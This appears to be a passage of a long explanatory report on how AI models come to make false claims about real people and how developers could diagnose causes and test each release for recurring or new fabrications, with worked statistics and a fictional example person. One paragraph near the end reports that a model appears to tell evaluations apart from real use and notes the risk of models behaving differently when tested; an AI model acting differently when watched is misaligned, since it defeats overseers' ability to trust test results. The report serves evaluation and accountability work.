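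The four regulators in the Canadian investigation found in May 2026 that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct information about themselves in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's newer measures as adequate and considered this part of the complaint conditionally resolved. The investigation took three years, and OpenAI had retired both models by the time it ended.

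An order in Holmen's case could have the same problem. noyb wants OpenAI to fine-tune "its model", but OpenAI has since replaced the model that produced the false answer with several newer ones in turn. An order that covered only the original model would correct one that ChatGPT's users no longer see. To help Holmen, the order would have to cover future models as well.

### What has to reach the next model

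Complaints about an old model do not carry over to a newly trained one. To pass on a correction, the developer has to store it outside the old model's weights, either as training data or as a question for testing the new model before release.

Correcting the assistant in conversation probably won't correct the next model. OpenAI trains on some user conversations, but it first removes identifying information. If someone tells the assistant that a claim about her is false, the next model might then learn that an unnamed person objected to an unspecified accusation, which won't help Vrask.

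A useful record would contain her name, enough context to distinguish her from Odette, the question that produced the claim, the claim and the evidence against it. The developer could turn it into training examples in which the model gives the right answer or abstains. It could also keep the question as a regression test, to be run on every new version to check that the fault hasn't come back. Without the test, the training could fail unnoticed, but the test alone wouldn't correct the model. The developer also needs to run the test with filters and search switched off, or it will learn only that the filter still works.

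Keeping such a record creates a privacy risk, because the company must store the false accusation next to the name of the person who wanted it gone. Some people would rather have the company delete everything, and they should be able to choose that. OpenAI already accepts a smaller risk of this kind, because it has to keep people's names on a blocklist to leave them out of future training.

Developers also have a legal reason to keep these records. A Delaware judge refused to disregard Starbuck's old complaints about Bard, and other courts may do the same.

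## How can one tell which cause produced a recurring claim?

A regression test can show that a false claim has come back, but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Taking down a web page won't help if the model is guessing, and training the model to abstain may not help if its search tool keeps finding pages about someone else. An investigator can narrow down the cause with checks, most of which only require questioning the model repeatedly. Suppose a new model falsely claims that Ottoline Vrask, the fictional surveyor, embezzled harbour funds.

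### Ask many times with search off

The investigator starts by switching off search and any filters, then asks the same question in many new conversations. The question must be neutral, because a leading one can produce the claim by itself. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini hallucinated more than twice as often about false statements when the statements came with an invented citation.

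Each question needs a new conversation because one false claim tends to lead to another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a claim by an open model with 8 billion parameters was 1.7 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported.

If the answers name many different crimes and careers, the model probably has little evidence about the person and is guessing instead of declining to answer, so there is little point in looking for a source. If one claim dominates, something is steering the model towards it, such as a false page, a namesake's record or a default guess. A default guess probably produces the same crime with a different court and year each time, while a false page or a namesake's record would tend to produce the same court and year as well.

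If the claim never appears, it may have come from search or from a leading question in the original conversation. A rare claim can also fail to appear because the investigator asked too few times.

### Measuring how much the answers scatter

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this check with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Calculating it takes three steps.

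1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. "She embezzled harbour funds" implies "she committed a crime", but not the reverse, so those two go into different groups.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

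The full method weights the groups by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. A simpler version performed about as well, and because it only counts the answers, it also works for closed models.

Suppose that the investigator asks two models what Vrask is best known for, and that every claim in the table is false.

| What the answers claim | Scattered set | Concentrated set |
|---|---|---|
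| She embezzled harbour funds | 2 | 9 |
| She set fire to a warehouse | 2 | 1 |
| Six other claims, one answer each | 6 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 2.92 bits | 0.47 bits |

In the scattered set, the two groups of two contribute 0.2 × log₂ 5 = 0.46 bits each, and the six single answers contribute 0.1 × log₂ 10 = 0.33 bits each. In the concentrated set, the large group contributes 0.14 bits and the single answer 0.33. The score for ten answers can range from zero, if they all mean the same thing, to 3.32 bits, if they all differ in meaning.

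Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 79 percent of the time, versus 69 percent for a measure that treats every difference in wording as a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues also tested it on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But for an accusation, the question would need careful wording, since "What did Vrask embezzle?" implies that she embezzled something.

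The grouping can also go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the method separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, so a correct answer looked uncertain. An investigator could avoid this by grouping the answers twice, first by crime alone and then by crime, court and year.

Semantic entropy detects arbitrary inventions because they change from one answer to the next. It misses errors that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because nine matching answers look the same whether they are true or false. Consistent errors are also the most likely to recur exactly. If a new model had the same tendencies as the old one, one answer from each would match 82 percent of the time in the concentrated example and 14 percent in the scattered one.

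Consistent errors are fairly common. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, asked a small Llama 3 model each question ten times, and for about 12 percent of its hallucinations all ten answers were identical. In long answers, Chakrabarti found that false claims directly following another false claim had 28 to 34 percent lower semantic entropy than the first in the series. Uncertainty-based detection is therefore more likely to miss these later claims, which outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one.

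The score also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. *HACK* (2025) reports more high-certainty hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, so two model versions should be compared at the same temperature.

When an investigator already knows that a claim is false, low entropy is mainly a reason to look for a specific cause. It does not prove that a false page taught the model the claim. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of models that answered wrongly with high certainty even though they had the correct information.

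### Turn search on and read the pages

Next, the investigator repeats the question with search on. If the claim appears only then, a retrieved page probably caused it, and reading the pages should show how. A page may falsely accuse Ottoline, or it may be about Odette Vrask, the fictional treasurer who did embezzle the funds, in which case the model has confused the two women. If no page mentions embezzlement, the model added the accusation itself. Thomas Germain, the journalist who planted the false hot dog ranking, told Scientific American that AI answers sometimes link to pages that don't contain the information.

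The same interview includes an unusually clear case of a retrieval error. Germain had also published an article about invented traffic police who were brilliant at Hula-Hooping. When his interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview described the officers and brought up Germain's website.

Most cases involve several pages. An investigator can test each one by giving the model the retrieved text directly and leaving out a different page each time. If the accusation disappears only when one page is missing, that page is needed to produce it. If two pages both make the accusation, removing either one may change nothing, so the investigator may need to remove both.

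If the claim appears with search off but not with search on, it is a hidden claim.

### Change the name

The investigator can then change one part of the question at a time, again with search off. Replacing "Ottoline Vrask" with an invented name while keeping the profession and town measures the default guess. The test needs several invented names because any one of them might resemble a real person's. If the model accuses Vrask of embezzlement in 62 of 100 answers and invented surveyors in 55 of 100, nearly all of the effect is unrelated to her, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

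If the model rarely accuses invented surveyors, the accusation depends on the name. Changing only the first name tests whether the surname is enough to produce it. A model that also accuses "Maren Vrask" has probably associated the surname with Odette's case.

The results of slightly misspelling the name are harder to interpret. The misspelling can turn a familiar name into an unfamiliar one, so the model may abstain. That would suggest that the model recognises the correct spelling, which fits a claim that came from a page or a namesake better than one that was a default guess. In the finished product, a claim that appears only when the name is misspelt suggests that a filter blocks the correct spelling.

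Adding a detail that is true only of Ottoline, such as that she is a surveyor, should make the claim less frequent if the model was confusing her with Odette. But it can make the claim more frequent if the model learned it from a page about Ottoline. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models on made-up biographies and then asked them for a missing fact. The models were much more accurate when the question included the rest of the biography than when it gave only the name. So if adding "surveyor" makes the claim more frequent for Ottoline but not for invented people, a page about her is a more likely cause than confusion with Odette.

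### Compare models from before and after

If the claim first appeared online on a known date, the investigator can compare a model whose training data ended before that date with one whose data ended after it. For example, a page published in December 2025 could be in OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra but not in its crawl for GPT-5.2, which had already ended. If GPT-5.2 makes the same claim with search off, it can't have learned the claim from that page, which may itself be a copy of an AI answer.

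If only the newer model makes the claim, the evidence is weaker, because the two models also differ in size, post-training and how often they guess. Snoswell and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 with the far larger GPT-3 has the same weakness. Asking both models about invented people helps to show whether the newer model produces more accusations about everyone, in which case the page need not be the reason.

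If a developer reveals the probabilities of possible next words, those probabilities can show a tendency that would not appear in sampled answers. In one test of GPT-3.5, Snoswell and colleagues found that the 17 most likely continuations of a passage all gave the false term "vegetative electron microscopy".

A false claim is easiest to date when researchers plant it themselves. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a team invented a disease called "bixonimania" and, starting in early 2024, published two blog posts and two research reports about it. Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity later treated the disease as real. ChatGPT's answer changed over a few days from probably made up to real, so a single answer can be misleading.

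The chatbots could not have learned about bixonimania, an invented disease, from any page written before 2024. They may have learned about it from the fake reports during training, but they may instead have found those reports by searching, or accepted the disease because the question mentioned it. Asking them, with search off, about a second invented disease that nobody had written about would help to distinguish training from the other two explanations.

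### Search the training data

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can look for a claim in it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training.

The tool uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a passage like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the longest and rarest, and displays up to ten documents containing each one. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

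A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The matching text may also be about someone else, since the words "embezzled harbour funds" could come from a report on Odette. The investigator has to find and read documents that contain both Ottoline's name and the accusation.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, found the same problem with invented software packages. Of 29 that Llama 3 70B produced, the names of 21 appeared in C4, an open collection of web text. When the researchers read some of the matching documents for the models they tested, they found names belonging to files in someone's own project or to programs in another language. The model had the name from real text but used it in the wrong place. Meta hasn't published Llama 3's training data, so C4 was also only a stand-in for it.

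They also looked at 500 cases in which Llama and OLMo models named the wrong college for a US senator. C4 commonly included a Wikipedia article with the correct college, so missing information is a poor explanation for many of those errors. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The models probably made up the meetings because the question asked about them.

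Failing to find a match doesn't prove that the claim is missing from the training data, because the tool looks for exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with the names changed, and it did much worse than another method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. Similarly, a search for "Ottoline Vrask embezzled harbour funds" would miss a newspaper report that said "the surveyor, O. Vrask, admitted taking the money". However, if no form of her name appears in the complete training data, the model can't have learned the claim from a document that names her.

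Outsiders can't run this search on a closed model's training data. They can search Common Crawl, but they don't know which of its pages the developer kept after filtering or what other data it added. Snoswell and colleagues note that copyright takedowns have also hindered attempts to reconstruct some training datasets. The developer could run the search, since OLMoTrace works for any model as long as the person using the tool has the full training data. An index of the text would be enough to find every page that contains a particular name, even without an index by person.

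### Train the model with and without the documents

Only an experiment can settle whether certain documents caused a claim. A developer would train two models the same way, except for leaving the suspect documents out of one model's training data, then ask both the same neutral question many times with search off. If the claim appears in 60 percent of answers from the model trained on the documents and 2 percent of the other's, the documents caused most of those appearances. If the rates are the same, something else caused the claim. Ideally, the developer would train several such pairs, because small random differences in training can also change a model's answers.

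Hubble comes closest to this design. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text alone, and the other on the same text with biographies and other passages inserted. They randomly chose how many times each passage would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so a single training run tested the effect of many passages.

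With 16 copies of the passages, the larger model trained on the smaller corpus recovered missing personal details with close to 100 percent accuracy, provided the question supplied most of the biography. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus five times as large. Models could no longer recover the details at the end of training if the passages appeared only in the first quarter, but recovered more than usual if they appeared only in the last quarter. A false page can therefore be in the training data without affecting the finished model.

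When the larger model was trained on many differently worded versions of a biography instead of exact copies, it became better at answering from the name alone. An accusation that many websites retell in their own words may therefore be easier for a model to learn than one they copy, and filtering out duplicates won't remove it.

Two other studies removed documents from the training data and retrained the model. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) deleted the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions, about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the original model already did badly on them. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested false claims rather than true facts. It planted falsehoods, such as that a cheese came from Canada instead of Italy, then removed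 the ten training examples per subject that seemed most influential. The retrained model repeated the falsehoods less often when the study chose those examples with attribution methods, which estimate each example's effect on an answer, than when it used simpler methods.

Attribution methods could reduce how much retraining a developer has to do. Influence functions, one such method, estimate how a model's output would change if a given document were removed from its training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) checked such estimates by removing documents from a small dataset and retraining. However, Liu and colleagues think influence functions require too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

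None of these experiments followed a false claim about a person from one model generation to the next. A developer could do this by adapting Hubble's design. The developer would insert harmless falsehoods about invented people into one model's training text, remove a random half of them from the next model's training text, and see which ones the next model repeats. This would need hardly any extra computing, because the developer is training both models anyway.

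### Reading the results together

Several causes can act at once. The model may guess because it has little evidence about a person, take the crime from a namesake, and then retrieve a page that seems to confirm it. Suppose the accusation appears in 60 of 100 answers about Ottoline, 45 of 100 about other people called Vrask, and 25 of 100 about invented surveyors with other surnames. As a rough estimate, 25 of the 60 come from the default guess, 20 from the surname, and 15 from something specific to Ottoline. The true shares may differ, because one cause can strengthen another.

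The table shows what to expect if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Many answers, search off | Changed name or added detail | Model trained before the claim was online | Training data, if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence and guessing | Claims scatter | Invented people get scattered claims too | Also guesses | Little or nothing about her |
| Default guess | Same crime, details vary | Invented surveyors get the same accusation | Probably makes it too | Crime linked to similar people |
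| Name conflation | Namesake's crime and details | Rarer with a detail true only of her | Makes it if the namesake's case was already online | Pages about the namesake |
| False page in training, whether a person or an AI wrote it | Same crime and details | Tied to her full name; details may strengthen it | Does not make it | A page that accuses her |
| Earlier model's weights or output | Same claim as the earlier model | Similar pattern to the earlier model | Makes it if it is the earlier model | Perhaps synthetic text that names her |
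| Retrieved page | Claim absent | Depends on which pages the search finds | Makes it only with search on | Possibly nothing |
| Lost filter or instruction | Claim present | Depends on what first caused the claim | Makes it if unfiltered and the cause is older | Depends on what first caused the claim |

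## How could a lab test for false claims about real people before each release?

Before releasing a new model, a developer can check whether an old false claim has survived by asking the model about the same person many times. To also catch new fabrications, and to notice if the model has stopped discussing people, the test needs several groups of names and a way to score every claim in an answer. No developer is known to run this whole test, though several publish results from parts of it.

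### Whom to ask about

| Group | Record to check against | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| People with a reported false claim | The complaint and the evidence against it | The claim is back, or a new one has replaced it |
| Little-documented people who consented | Their own documents and statements | The model invents facts about people like them |
| Pairs who share a name | A separate record for each person | The model mixes them up |
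| Well-known people | Published biographies | The model has lost accurate answers |
| Invented names | None | The model describes people who don't exist |

A lab would naturally start with the claims people have reported, but it can learn little from them about how the model treats people who have never looked themselves up. A sample of volunteers gives a better idea of that, and the volunteers can supply records to check the answers against, which hardly anyone else can do for a private person.

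In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) used her own archive as such a record. She had drafted 366 first-person anecdotes with ChatGPT for a gift book, and an AI auditor compared each one with her two memoirs, her talks and her other writing. The auditor confirmed 12, found 19 that the record contradicted, and couldn't settle the other 335. The failure rate is a poor guide to how models answer ordinary questions, because the prompts were nearly requests for invention. But if an archive with two memoirs can't settle most claims, a surveyor's staff page will settle almost none. Volunteers should therefore also list things that have never happened to them or don't apply to them, such as having a conviction or children. They still won't be typical, since someone with an old conviction is less likely to sign up.

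For shared names, a developer could start with the 500 ambiguous names that *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) collected from Wikipedia. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average. All of those people have Wikipedia pages, so the developer would need to add pairs like Ottoline and Odette Vrask, in which one person is much harder to find.

Answers about invented people are the easiest to score, because any biography of a nonexistent person is fabricated. Jung and Gonen (2026) built *PhantomBench* from more than 60,000 nonexistent terms, events and places, which they made by recombining parts of real names and discarding any result that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They left out people, but the same method would work for them. They also found that models respond to invented names much as they do to rare real ones, so invented names can partly stand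 in for private people without risking anyone's privacy. A name that appears nowhere online may still belong to someone, so it is safer to pair each name with an invented town.

Storing reported claims carries a privacy risk, because a leak of the list would spread every accusation on it. Article 10 of the EU's GDPR also restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences, and a regulator might decide that this includes false accusations. Encrypting the file doesn't fully solve the problem, because the test has to give each name to the model. A developer could run the test on its own machines, keep the questions and answers out of ordinary logs, limit who can open the file, and delete an entry when the person asks. Renze published only the date and verdict for each anecdote in her data, withholding the texts so that false stories about her wouldn't circulate forever.

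Publishing the list would also spoil the test, because later models could train on it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording benchmark questions cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points in law and in ethics, which suggests that models had partly memorised the originals. A developer can publish its method and totals, keep the real names private, and generate new invented names for each release. If the developer has trained the model on the right answer to "Did Ottoline Vrask embezzle harbour funds?", a correct answer to that exact question shows only that the model remembers its training, so the test should use wordings that the training did not.

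### What to ask, and which system to ask

The basic question should be neutral, such as "Who is Ottoline Vrask, the surveyor from Pell Harbour?" Another version should contain a false premise, such as "Why did Ottoline Vrask go to prison?" A third should leave out her name. ChatGPT falsely accused the law professor Jonathan Turley when someone asked it for a list of offenders, and a test that named someone in every question would have missed that.

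Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Jung and Gonen asked six open models about invented terms and entities. The models treated them as real 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4 percent of the time when asked what they meant. In Naser's audit, the share of invented references was 12 to 24 percentage points higher for all ten models when he asked for "recent and influential" work than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work. The developer should therefore report the results for each wording separately. Otherwise, a release could appear to improve just because the new test included fewer leading questions.

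The test also needs to cover the languages people are likely to use when asking about the person. An English-only test would have missed the invented lawsuits that the Apertus 1.5 models accepted as real in Serbian.

The lab should put each question to both the bare model and the finished product, with search on and off. Testing only the finished product would miss false claims that the bare model makes but the product hides. Results with search on go out of date as the web changes, so the lab should repeat those tests regularly after the release.

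A passed test applies only to the version tested, and a product name doesn't always identify a single version. In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions under the same names. A false claim missing from one version of a model could still have appeared in the other.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though so far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Short, casual questions about a person are probably hard to recognise as a test, but 3,000 questions in the same format may not be. OpenAI's tests for disallowed content include prompts that resemble real traffic, with identifying details removed. A developer could likewise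 copy the style of real questions about people and insert the test names.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A model-written biography usually mixes true and false claims, so marking the whole answer right or wrong loses most of the information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for scoring such a biography in parts.

1. Ask the model for a biography.
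2. Split the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information.
3. Check each statement against a chosen source, in their case Wikipedia.
4. Divide the number of supported statements by the total, leaving out answers in which the model abstained.

A lab could ask each new model to write biographies of real people, split them into individual claims, and check each claim against a reliable source. "FActScore", a 2023 paper, tested models this way on 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia supported 58 percent of ChatGPT's claims overall, but that share fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, so a test that asks only for short answers may miss many errors.

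Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so most later methods use language models both to split text into claims and to check them. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several of these methods. SAFE searches the web for each fact, VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and VeriFastScore saves time by extracting and checking claims in roughly one step.

The score gives every claim equal weight, so it can't serve as a release test by itself. Suppose a model's output contains four claims about Ottoline Vrask: that she is a surveyor, works in Pell Harbour, embezzled harbour funds and has two sons. The last two are false, and the score counts them equally.

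| Claim | Her record | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor | Supports it | Correct |
| Works in Pell Harbour | Supports it | Correct |
| Embezzled harbour funds | Contradicts it; the old model made the same claim | Exact recurrence |
| Has two sons | Contradicts it; the old model did not claim this | Renewed fabrication |

The answer scores 50 percent. It would score the same if the model replaced the embezzlement claim with a wrong birthday, which would be much less harmful. Counting the outcomes separately shows this difference. Refusals to say anything about her and claims that her record can't confirm or refute each need their own count.

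This method can fail when people share a name. Chiang and Lee describe a biography of Dick Hanley in which a Llama 2 model combined a swimmer's date of birth with an American football figure's date of death. Each fact was true of some Dick Hanley, so the biography scored 100 percent. Their modified score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then finds the best-matching person and checks the group against that person's page alone. It gave two open models scores 8 to 16 percent lower than FActScore did. So when a judge scores an answer about Ottoline, the lab should give it only her record. If the judge could search the web, it might mistake a report of Odette's trial for support for the accusation.

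Automatic judges also make other mistakes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it had accepted, but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. VeriScore rejects a true claim if its search finds nothing to support it, which will happen often with little-documented people. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subjects' Wikipedia articles instead of search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites research showing that judges' behaviour varies between languages and that a judge may rate the same answer differently the second time.

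Splitting responses into claims is also unreliable. When VeriScore was run twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. If the lab already knows which claim it is testing for, it would be better to skip the splitting and ask the judge one closed question, such as whether the answer states or implies that Ottoline Vrask embezzled money. Renze's results give this some support. Other AI raters repeated part of her audit and agreed with the original ratings on 95 to 98 percent of the anecdotes when judging whether the record confirmed them, but on only 63 to 82 percent when choosing among four categories. Agreement on the simpler question was high partly because the record confirmed almost none of the anecdotes.

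A person should read every serious accusation that the judge flags, as well as a random sample of the answers it passes, so that the developer can estimate how many accusations the judge misses. The judge should also check claims against the written record rather than its own memory, because models share errors and the judge might make the same one as the model it is testing.

### Stopping a model from passing by refusing

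A model that refused to discuss anyone would make no false claims about people, but it would be useless for looking them up. Answers that say very little have already distorted one factuality score. Among the training methods that Amatya and colleagues compared, the one with the highest share of supported claims in biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

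The test includes well-known people to prevent this. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores how many of the relevant facts an answer covers as well as how many of its claims are right, so very short answers lose points. The developer can also limit how many correct answers a new model may lose. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It sets how readily the model abstains based on how many previously correct answers the model would lose. For questions about people, the limit might be two in every 100 correct answers.

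If Ottoline's birthday isn't public, "I don't know" is the best possible answer. But if an earlier version correctly gave a prime minister's birthday and the new version answers "I don't know", the developer should count that against the new version.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The term comes from research on image recognition, where *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all items that are negative flips. The average score can improve despite these flips, because the new version may fix more errors than it introduces.

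In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates within families of small open models. They asked the old and new versions the same questions and measured the rate of negative flips, meaning the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong. The rate ranged from 2.6 percent in grade-school mathematics to 55.2 percent in harder mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it was between 24.7 and 29.3 percent for all five updates. The table shows three of the results.

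| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Previously right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | Grade-school mathematics | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 24.7% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | Harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

Gemma 2 was much better than its predecessor but gave wrong answers to a quarter of the questions the older model had got right. In an example from another model family, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one chose the howler monkey.

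Many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On MMLU-Pro, flips were concentrated among questions the old model answered with low confidence. Correct answers about little-documented people are probably low-confidence too, so they may be especially likely to disappear in an update. Sheng and Lu didn't test questions about people, though.

Flip rates from different studies may not be comparable, because they can use different denominators. Qwen3 wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 MMLU-Pro questions that Qwen2.5 had got right, which is 29.3 percent of those questions but 12.2 percent of all 3,000. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) proposes another measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old one did not make. For Qwen3, that share is about 22 percent.

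Asking each question only once also makes it hard to tell real changes from luck. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 questions to two versions of Llama, ten times each. The newer version's average was 1.6 points higher, but it did reliably worse on about 10 percent of the questions, meaning by more than chance variation between answers could easily explain. A test that took one answer per question missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and 25 percent of the changes it did show were noise.

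The ordinary definition of a flip is too narrow for claims about people because it ignores items that both versions get wrong. On those items, the newer version may repeat the older one's false claim or make up a different one, so the developer would also need to compare the two versions' wrong answers.

| Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Same false claim | Exact recurrence |
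| False claim | Different false claim | Renewed fabrication |
| False claim | Correct answer or abstention | Fixed |
| Correct answer or abstention | False claim | Negative flip |
| Correct answer | Abstention | Lost answer |

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, also argue for tracking items that both versions get wrong, but for a different reason. They think a new model that can't give the right answer should at least make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to work around it. This makes sense for a summarising tool but would be bad for Ottoline. Their training method pulls the new model towards the old one's predictions wherever the new model is wrong, and it reduced negative flips by up to 40 percent. A developer who used this method on answers about people without first removing the old model's false claims could bring back an old accusation.

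### How many answers are enough?

If a model makes a false claim in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing no case in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| How often the model makes the claim | Chance that 30 answers miss it | Answers needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
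| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

If a lab finds no case of the claim in n answers, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, the claim could still appear in up to about 1 percent of the model's answers, and no number of clean answers can prove that the rate is zero.

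These figures apply to one way of asking. Suppose the claim appears in 1 percent of answers to one of ten wordings and never in the others. If the developer spreads 300 answers evenly over the ten, only 30 use the wording that can produce the claim, and the test will miss it 74 percent of the time. To test for a serious claim, the developer therefore needs the full number of answers for each important wording, language and setup.

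The rule also works for people. If a model makes no serious false claim about any of 500 volunteers, up to 0.6 percent of similar people could still be affected, which is 6,000 in every million. Testing volunteers is the best available answer to the objection that a list of known cases doesn't show what happens to everyone else, but it depends on the volunteers being a fair sample and on the lab asking enough questions about each of them.

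Detecting a difference in how often two versions make a false claim takes more answers than finding the claim in one of them. An ordinary significance test requires about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent.

False alarms increase as the list grows. Suppose the judge wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 1,000, and the lab collects 300 answers about each person. Even if the model made no false claims, each person would have a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so about 520 people on a list of 2,000 would appear to have a problem. Reviewers could check the flagged answers by hand, because there would be only about 600 of them out of 600,000.

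Comparing versions person by person causes a similar problem. If the developer tests answers about 5,000 people and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each, the new model will seem worse for about 250 of them by chance. Retesting those 250 with new answers would leave about 12 or 13 false alarms.

### A release rule that takes severity into account

A developer could set a separate limit for each kind of false claim, so that fixing minor errors can't offset a serious new one. With a single weighted total, it can. If a false murder accusation counts 100 and a wrong birthday counts 1, a model that gets 200 more birthdays right and makes one new false murder accusation has a better score. The following numbers are a proposal, and reasonable people could choose stricter ones.

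| Severity | Examples, all false | Highest rate allowed | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | Murder, sexual abuse | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Serious | Embezzlement, plagiarism | 1% | 299 |
| Minor | Wrong employer or degree | 10% | 29 |

Testing 500 known grave claims would take about 1.5 million answers in each setup. If a short answer costs a fifth of a cent to generate, the answers would cost about $3,000 per setup, which a large developer can easily afford. Searches, scoring and human checks would cost extra.

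The developer can't simply block a release whenever a claim appears once. Even if the model made each of the 500 claims in only one answer in 10,000, far below the limit, about 130 of them would appear at least once. A workable rule would have four steps.

1. If there is no case in 2,995 answers, the item passes.
2. If there is a case, a person checks that the answer really makes the claim.
3. If it does, the developer collects 10,000 new answers. A model at the limit would make the claim about ten times, and a model far below it about once.
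4. If the rate is above the limit, the developer delays the release until it has fixed the problem and the new version has passed with fresh answers.

For serious claims, the developer could allow one case in 473 answers instead of none in 299. This gives the same 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, and a good model is less likely to fail through bad luck.

These limits should apply to the finished product. If a claim exceeds the limit only in the bare model, the developer might release the product with a filter and record the claim as hidden, so that the next team knows the filter is still needed. But if the developer plans to publish the weights or sell access to the bare model, the bare model should pass too.

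Beyond the requirement on known claims, the new version should make no more serious false claims about the volunteers and shared names than the old one did, and it should stay within the limit on lost correct answers. Otherwise, a developer could fix every complaint it received and still release a model that was worse for everyone who hadn't complained.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI's published tests come closest to this design, because the GPT-6 Astra system card covers repeats of errors that users had flagged. The Verge reports that OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.5 Instant on flagged conversations, where it made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims. According to karozieminski, the GPT-5.5 system card also reports accuracy for individual factual claims. OpenAI's PersonQA test provides little information about errors involving people without a public profile.

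Anthropic tests honesty more generally, and the contents list of one of its system cards has separate entries for factual questions, factual honesty in several languages and false premises. Anthropic also reports that, on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Reporting both is useful because a single accuracy figure wouldn't show this trade-off, but the results don't show which version is safer for a private person.

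| Part of the test | What developers publish | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported false claims | OpenAI counts repeats of flagged errors | Separate results for named people, by severity |
| Little-documented people | Apertus: invented lawsuits against private persons | Volunteers with their own records |
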